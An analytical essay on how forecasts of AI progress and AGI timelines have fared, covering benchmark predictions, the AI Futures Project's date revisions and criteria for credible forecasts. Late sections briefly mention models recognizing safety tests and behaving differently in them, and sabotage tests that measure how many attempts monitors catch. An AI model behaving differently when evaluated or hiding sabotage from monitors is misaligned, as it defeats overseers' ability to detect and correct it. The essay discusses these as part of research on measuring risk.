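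Ordinary office work combines checkable tasks with judgment, and AI is not yet reliable enough at work that needs both. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

Surpassing human experts may also require different data than matching them does. An AI can learn to match good doctors by studying what they did and what happened to their patients. To become much better than any doctor, it may have to try treatments that nobody has used and wait for the results. In mathematics, an AI can use a proof checker to find out at once whether a new idea works. Automated research could therefore produce AI that far surpasses people in mathematics and programming well before AI surpasses them in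 medicine.

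## How earlier forecasts have fared

Many forecasts of AI benchmark scores, revenue and advances in mathematics have reached their target dates and can now be checked against what happened. It is still too early to check predictions about what automated researchers would achieve.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with events over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were almost the only people who were too optimistic, and Todd thinks they were only slightly so. Someone who expected these leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

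Several of the forecasts in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
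| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | September 2026 |

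Todd's forecasts for the first two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low, which Todd attributes to two mistakes. First, nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between that trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. Second, Todd underestimated how quickly low scores can climb. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses to combine benchmarks, an improvement that takes one model from 2% to 4% would take another from 50% to 67%.

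Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

Todd has a stake in the verdict, having argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many critics dismissed the article as company hype. The retrospective includes Todd's own misses, but Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and most of them concern mathematics, programming and revenue, where AI has done especially well. The forecasts' misses are also correlated. One unexpectedly good generation of models raises scores on many tests at once, so six low forecasts may amount to only one or two surprises.

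Another group of forecasters did much better on some of the same questions. Epoch AI scored a survey in which people predicted AI's benchmark results for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best actual result was 40.7%. They were also about right on RE-Bench, but 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Todd had predicted 32% on FrontierMath for a full year later, an error these forecasters avoided with less information.

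### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that had resolved. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on each of four AI benchmarks.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
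| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from the same advances in language models, so the true ratio is much lower. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

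Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on the AI benchmarks but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology.

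The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. This is good evidence for extrapolation over a few years, though the rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

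People's accuracy on the resolved short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks such as extinction. The superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks and their good reputation are therefore both weak grounds for judging their low estimate of extinction risk.

Forecasters have also disagreed about when AI would forecast as well as they do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10–15 years, while Cowen expected one or two. The institute's 2026 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* favors Cowen's estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters is still open, because AI systems have so far only matched them.

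### Predictions that were too fast

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Forecasters in the survey that Epoch AI scored also overestimated progress on this test. They predicted 88% by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%.

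Time horizons also fell short of some expectations in 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, was the first model to pass eight hours by METR's central estimate.

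Company leaders have made more prominent predictions that failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known public predictions, had settled five by August 2026 and counted four as missed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Much earlier, Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The fifth prediction, the Olympiad gold medal, was counted as correct.

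There is no clear date on which Amodei's prediction came true, because that depends largely on whose code is counted. AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but "most" could be far below the 90% he predicted, and one company's code is a small part of the world's.

Company leaders fare much worse in the ledger than in Todd's summary, partly because the ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably also the boldest. Todd's rule is also generous, since it lets a prediction take three times as long as promised. In December 2025, the most optimistic people at Anthropic and OpenAI gave dates of 2027 and 2028 for AGI. If the same ratio applied, AGI that was forecast for the end of 2027 could arrive at any time from then until the end of 2031. Leaders can also be right when most experts are wrong. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief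 executive, with being one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published its members' past median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, which it now defines as TED-AI. The April 2026 row applies the shift of roughly a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that month.

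| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, first half (Kokotajlo) and July (Lifland) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August 2025 (Kokotajlo) | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

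The largest change came before *AI 2027*, when Lifland's median forecast moved 29 years closer in four years. One reason Lifland gave in 2022 was having badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks that surprised the tournament's forecasters.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later in 2025 more because its model changed than because of developments in AI. In December, using Lifland's inputs, the group's new model gave a date for a superhuman coder five years later than the old time-horizon model had. The group attributed about two of those years to a smaller effect from early research automation (including a bug fix), one to slower growth in companies' computing power and staff, and one to including experiment compute in the model. The remaining year came from updated estimates, with about seven months of it due to time horizons growing more slowly than the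 old model had predicted.

In 2026 new data moved the forecasts back toward earlier dates. By April, METR had measured several stronger models, and both forecasters had shortened their estimates of how long time horizons take to double. In August the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again and wrote that better modeling and evidence had made it "somewhat more confident". Kokotajlo's version of the model gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

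The group also judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, up from the 65% that Lifland and Kokotajlo had calculated in February. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, but its apparent accuracy depends on what graders compare. METR's measured horizons grew at 1.04 times the speed of the model's central trajectory, but at only 0.66 times the speed of the curve the group had published by mistake. Naam found that the scenario's horizons at 80% success were more than 100 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and Google. By mid-2026, China had also not merged its AI projects into a national effort, although the scenario had predicted that it would.

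METR's report on Anthropic followed in November. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it a 1.7-fold acceleration, which was five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. In August, the probability of this had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's. The whole group now expected a SAR in 2027.

The size of the error depends on whether METR's estimate is right. The low end of METR's range implies a labor uplift of only about 1.7, the same as a private estimate by Greenblatt that Kokotajlo had used in August. If that figure is right, the model might have needed little correction.

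### Updating on evidence or fitting it afterwards

Forecasters should change their dates when the evidence changes, and in December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote down what would change his. He would move them earlier if benchmark scores kept growing at the same pace, or if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, though he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Time horizons kept growing quickly, revenue grew faster than fourfold in the early months of 2026, and he moved his dates earlier, as he had said he would. A revision of a few years is also small compared with the group's stated uncertainty, since Lifland's 80% range for full coding automation ran from 2027 to 2085.

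The history also supports a less favorable reading, that the data constrain the model too weakly for it to predict much. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that the one controlling whether time horizons grow superexponentially could alone move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. With that much freedom, forecasters can usually adjust a model to fit a surprise afterward. The three methods that gave similar dates for an Automated Coder in August all relied on thresholds chosen by the same few people, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

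If a forecaster has used all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Kokotajlo's median moved later throughout 2025 and then earlier throughout 2026, which suggests he may have been adjusting too slowly each time. Mowshowitz thinks people who changed their minds in November had also been adjusting too slowly, while Tadepalli thinks they are now adjusting too quickly. There have been too few revisions to show who is right.

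The 2025 revisions mainly suggest that the model was loosely constrained, while the 2026 revisions mainly suggest that the forecasters respond to data. Together they give a rough measure of error that doesn't depend on the model's own ranges. Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later, and by November 2026 most of that change had reversed. A forecast that a SAR will arrive within about a year could therefore easily be wrong by more than a year.

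### How far the record can be trusted

For quantities that are already measured, past forecasts suggest that extending the recent trend works better than assuming it will soon slow. Doing so would have improved most of the forecasts in Todd's table. Predicting progress faster than the trend, to correct for past forecasts that were too slow, is riskier. Anyone who did that in early 2025 would have forecast even higher SWE-bench scores than *AI 2027* did. Todd reports that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and has made more accurate forecasts since.

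Accurate one-year forecasts are much weaker evidence that forecasters can predict superintelligence than that they can predict next year's benchmark scores. A forecaster who correctly predicts a FrontierMath score has shown skill at extending a trend on a fixed test. Forecasting superintelligence also requires estimating a threshold that nobody has observed and having a theory of what happens after AI takes over research, and the scored questions didn't test either of these.

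The AI Futures Project thinks that forecasts based on computing power have a surprisingly good record over longer periods. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given it a 50% chance by 2028. These dates look better now than they did to most people at the time, but neither has arrived, and judging them by how close they are to current forecasts assumes that those are right. The roboticist Hans Moravec also based his forecasts on computing power. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

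It is too early to check any of the probabilities that forecasters now give for superintelligence or an AI catastrophe. Some blunter predictions have passed their deadlines and failed, including Good's for the twentieth century and Musk's for 2025. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and one is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will hardly distinguish between the two groups.

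## What a detailed forecast would need to show

Nobody can yet compare a forecast of superintelligence with the outcome, so people have to judge it by how the forecaster arrived at it. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues liken AGI forecasting to the early years of climate projection. The field has few models, most of them from a single team or person, and outsiders rarely try to reproduce them. (Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models drafted most of their own text, which the human researchers then checked and revised.) Their proposed remedies, together with the flaws that critics have found in particular forecasts, suggest seven requirements for anyone who gives a specific probability:

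1. an event that people could recognize if it happened
2. a measure closely tied to that event
3. a curve that has correctly predicted later data
4. results under rival curves and other plausible inputs
5. a separate probability for each link, with a statement of how the links depend on one another
6. predictions for the coming months that could fail
7. evidence that outsiders can inspect

### An event that people could recognize

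Sarma and colleagues describe war games held in 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected. A company can build an AI long before many people use it, and many people may use it before it measurably changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

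Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but had to define it more precisely before anyone could prove it right or wrong. Without such a definition, Anthropic and its critics could disagree in spring 2027 about whether the same models fulfilled the prediction.

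The METR pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* shows how much work it takes to define a forecasting question well. To ask about a threefold acceleration in effective compute, the researchers had to explain how better algorithms and more computing power combine (doubling both counts as a fourfold increase). They also imagined a panel of experts who would decide when two very different models were equally capable. Even so, some participants seem to have understood the question differently from others.

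The definition of TED-AI is also detailed, but nobody could run its test because that would require putting a future system in the present day. And a company might have such a system for months before outsiders knew. Lifland and colleagues could solve both problems by naming a panel to decide whether TED-AI had arrived, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for AGI.

### A measure tied to the event

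Time horizons vary greatly with the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% horizon is around 20 times as long on software tasks whose results are easy to check as on METR's suite. On tasks picked at random from work inside AI companies, the horizon is shorter than on METR's suite by a factor of 2 or 3. The horizons for easily checked tasks and company tasks therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, which is nearly two years of progress if horizons double every four months. A forecaster who uses time horizons has to show which of these kinds of work AI research most resembles.

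*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects. The table lists five that would help show how close a company is to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

| What to track | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Results from people alone, AI alone, and people with AI on the same research tasks | Whether people still improve on what AI does by itself | The result depends on the choice of tasks and people |
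| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast efficiency is improving | Something other than AI may be responsible, and the best achievable score may not be rising |
| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Software can't record people thinking away from their computers |
| Number of researchers | Whether a company needs fewer people | People may become more valuable until automation is complete, so the number could rise |
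| AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Whether AI is helping to choose directions | Staff may understate AI's role |

Comparing people and AI is the most direct test. If adding excellent human researchers no longer improved results across the full range of research tasks, the company would have something close to a SAR. Such trials are expensive, but where researchers have already measured human performance, testing AI alone on the same tasks costs little more. Chan and colleagues also want companies to record how they divide computing power among activities, which would help settle the dispute over Anthropic's experiment compute.

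### Curves that have faced new data and rivals

Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves meets the requirement to test against later data, but only for benchmark scores and similar measures. The AI Futures Model did badly on the most important new data it has been tested against, the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November. They then kept only the simulations that matched this acceleration, so the match is not evidence for the revised model. The revised model now needs to be tested against other data.

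Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to reproduce influential models, vary their inputs and build competing models with different structures. They also want red teams to look for circumstances in which a forecast would fail. Titotal's critique and METR's simpler model did some of this, but no institution organizes such work. Lifland and colleagues, who published their November forecast five days after METR's report, warned of possible modeling errors but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions. Other people will have to test the model before readers can share that confidence.

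Data can sometimes rule out a rival assumption. A commenter on Kwa's estimate of Anthropic's uplift points out that if coding takes half of researchers' time and every unit of code requires a fixed amount of other work, even instantaneous coding could at most double the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, so either the assumption is wrong or much of the extra code adds little. Another commenter's experience fits the second explanation. With AI, their team tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

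### A probability for each link

Carlsmith's model gives a probability for every premise, so a reader who disagrees with one of the probabilities can substitute another. Lifland and colleagues call a SAR in 2027 likely and put the chance of TED-AI by the end of that year at 35–65%. If "likely" means 70%, and TED-AI requires a SAR, then their forecast implies a 50–93% chance that TED-AI follows the SAR before the year ends. A reader who accepts the 70% but shares Tadepalli's doubts about the next step, and gives that step only a 20% chance, would put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 14%.

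The second probability must be conditional on a SAR already existing, because building one would make it more likely that AI can learn other kinds of judgment.

### Predictions that could fail early

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible" and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Because their predictions were dated, Lifland and Kokotajlo could compare them with actual progress, which they calculated was moving at 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

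The 65% came from averaging across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained why they preferred the 65% figure, but if they had chosen the method before seeing the results, readers would have no reason to suspect that the results influenced the choice.

The November forecast could have similar checkpoints. One version of the filtered model assumes that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, so the extra speed rose 3.5-fold in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. Another 3.5-fold rise in the extra speed would bring the total speedup to a factor of about 3.5 by May 2027, while linear growth would bring it to 2.2. If an evaluator then measured 1.8, both extrapolations would look too fast, well before the end of 2027.

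Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to learn whose forecasts deserve more weight. They cite an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers improved by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

### Evidence that outsiders can inspect

The AI Futures Project publishes its code, which allowed titotal to find mistakes in it. METR's assessment of Anthropic only partly meets the requirement, because Anthropic redacted some material. But METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's judgment.

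It also matters who paid for a measurement. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. For metrics that companies won't publish, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps release only industry-wide totals.

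### The forecast of TED-AI before 2028, link by link

The table applies the requirements to the November forecast.

| Link | What evaluators or companies measured | What the forecast assumes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's progress has sped up | AECI growth of 1.9 times the earlier rate, or 1.1 to 2.9 times under other choices of analysis | Scores on well-specified tasks reflect progress in general | An equally good measure for work without clear answers |
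| AI caused most of the speed-up | Training compute, headcount, AI use and staff opinions | AI is responsible for about 80%, as METR guessed | Published figures for experiment compute, and a randomized comparison of teams |
| The speed-up leads to a SAR in 2027 | Self-reported uplift and the share of research tasks AI does at each level of autonomy | Recent trends continue up to a threshold nobody has observed | Evidence that AI can choose research directions that later succeed |
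| A SAR leads to TED-AI before 2028 | Nothing in METR's assessment | Expertise in other fields is one more milestone in AI research | Evidence that AI can quickly master fields with slow or disputed results |
| Nobody slows development | Nothing, because the forecast sets this possibility aside | No substantial deliberate slowdown | The probability of a slowdown and its likely length |

The evidence is strongest for the first link and much weaker for the later ones. Better measurements of Anthropic's acceleration would therefore do little to narrow the 35–65% range for someone who mainly doubts the step from a SAR to TED-AI.

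### From a date to a probability of catastrophe

Suppose TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028. If it would then have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk by this route is 0.5%, and if that chance is 50%, the total is 25%. Raising the probability of TED-AI from the bottom of the 35–65% range to the top less than doubles the total, whereas raising the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 50% multiplies it by fifty.

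Forecasters disagree by almost as much about less extreme events. The METR pilot study covered four, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of global energy use within a year. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher figures when they assumed that AI progress would accelerate threefold or even tenfold, but they still disagreed widely about its effects. The study had only 18 participants, and energy use could double in an economic boom.

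A detailed forecast would first need to add evidence on alignment, meaning whether training gives AI the goals its developers intended. Lifland and colleagues say that companies "are not on track to align a SAR", a claim separate from the dates they forecast. Many companies test their models for deception and sabotage, but Chan and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognize such tests and behave differently in them, so a good result is only weak reassurance.

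Evidence on safeguards would show whether people could catch a misaligned AI. A company could tell an AI to sabotage experiments in a realistic copy of its systems and report how many attempts its monitors caught. This test wouldn't show how often AI would attempt sabotage without being told to. A record of real incidents would help, but it would leave out any attempts that AI had successfully hidden. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend looking at several metrics together. They would be especially concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while the company was finding more defects in AI's work.

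Fast progress alone doesn't mean the danger is already high. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though they may have crossed its early warning threshold.

A probability of catastrophe must also account for how people respond. Mowshowitz thinks very fast self-improvement would probably kill everyone, but notes that companies could choose to stop or governments could make them. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a SAR and perhaps the trained model, which would weaken a pause by American companies alone. Because early arrival leaves less time to respond, a forecaster can't multiply the chance of TED-AI in 2027 by the chance of catastrophe from a scenario set in 2050.

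Forecasts can change what people do. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which chip companies treated as a target and so helped to fulfill. A warning about AI might instead help prevent what it predicts by persuading governments to act. To be useful to governments, a forecaster should give at least two probabilities, one with a specified policy and one without it.

### Forecasts of slow progress

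Forecasts of slow progress have to meet the same requirements. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast a well-defined event, but its dates came from judgment, not a tested curve. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions, which found that experts' dates for AGI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. Forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction. The panel's dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters were 24 and 21 years away. That may be a coincidence, and the historical data are limited, but the panel's agreement on dates in this range is weak evidence that those dates are right.

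Narayanan and Kapoor make some testable predictions but give no probabilities. Erdil gives probabilities, but his predictions for 2027 hardly distinguish his view from Kokotajlo's.

A forecast of slow progress would be better if it included the cause of the slowdown. In March 2025 Todd predicted that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and software that lets them act as agents. So far all four have. Someone who expects a long wait for superintelligence could say which of them will stop working, and by when.

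Tadepalli has less to prove than either side, because pointing out a gap in an argument doesn't require proposing another date. But calling superintelligence in 2027 unlikely is a claim about probability, and it needs its own support.

These requirements are more useful for deciding how much weight to give a forecast than for accepting or rejecting it. A forecast could meet all seven and still be wrong because something unprecedented happened, and a vague warning could turn out to be right. Companies may train their models to do well on any measure that forecasters choose. Publishing the evidence behind a forecast could also help other developers go faster, which was Anthropic's reason for its redactions. Independent checks take time, and Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI is very close, most of the research they recommend won't matter.

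### Whether policy should wait for better evidence

Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development now, followed by an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to justify restrictions with more than forecasters' judgment. Sarma and colleagues present the case for each approach. If very powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe, whereas if it arrives in 2050, early spending on expertise and testing will still have been useful. But hasty regulation could protect large companies from competition and prevent innovations, a loss nobody could measure. People can also use extreme stakes to justify almost any precaution.

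A simple calculation shows why the amount of evidence needed depends on the policy. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe without the policy, L the loss it would cause, e the fraction of the risk that the policy removes, and C the policy's cost. The expected benefit exceeds the cost if

p × e × L > C

Suppose the loss would be $10 trillion and a policy would remove a tenth of the risk. If the policy costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile when p is above 0.1%. If it costs $500 billion, p must be above 50%, or above 10% if the policy would remove half of the risk. Governments therefore need much less evidence to require confidential reporting or better security than to impose a long worldwide pause.

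The formula doesn't settle the dispute. For human extinction, L is so large that even a tiny p would justify enormous costs, and critics of the precautionary argument fear this kind of abuse. Narayanan and Kapoor also think restricting AI would probably increase the risk, which would make e negative. Estimating e requires evidence about the policy itself, and trends in AI abilities don't provide it.

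Waiting is risky too, because some of the missing evidence may become available only after a company has built a dangerous system. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments base security measures on the shorter of the plausible timelines and respond to a dangerous capability as soon as it exists, even if nobody is selling it. They say policies on jobs can wait for observed effects, although governments need to set up benefits and retraining programs years in advance.

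Sarma and colleagues also suggest signs that should make people reconsider long timelines, such as AI completing multiweek software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against tying automatic responses to these signs, because AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy, and people dispute what each one means.

That record is also a reason to agree on a response in advance. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress would be more useful if an outside evaluator with full access decided when the company had crossed it, and if Anthropic had already committed to what it would do next.
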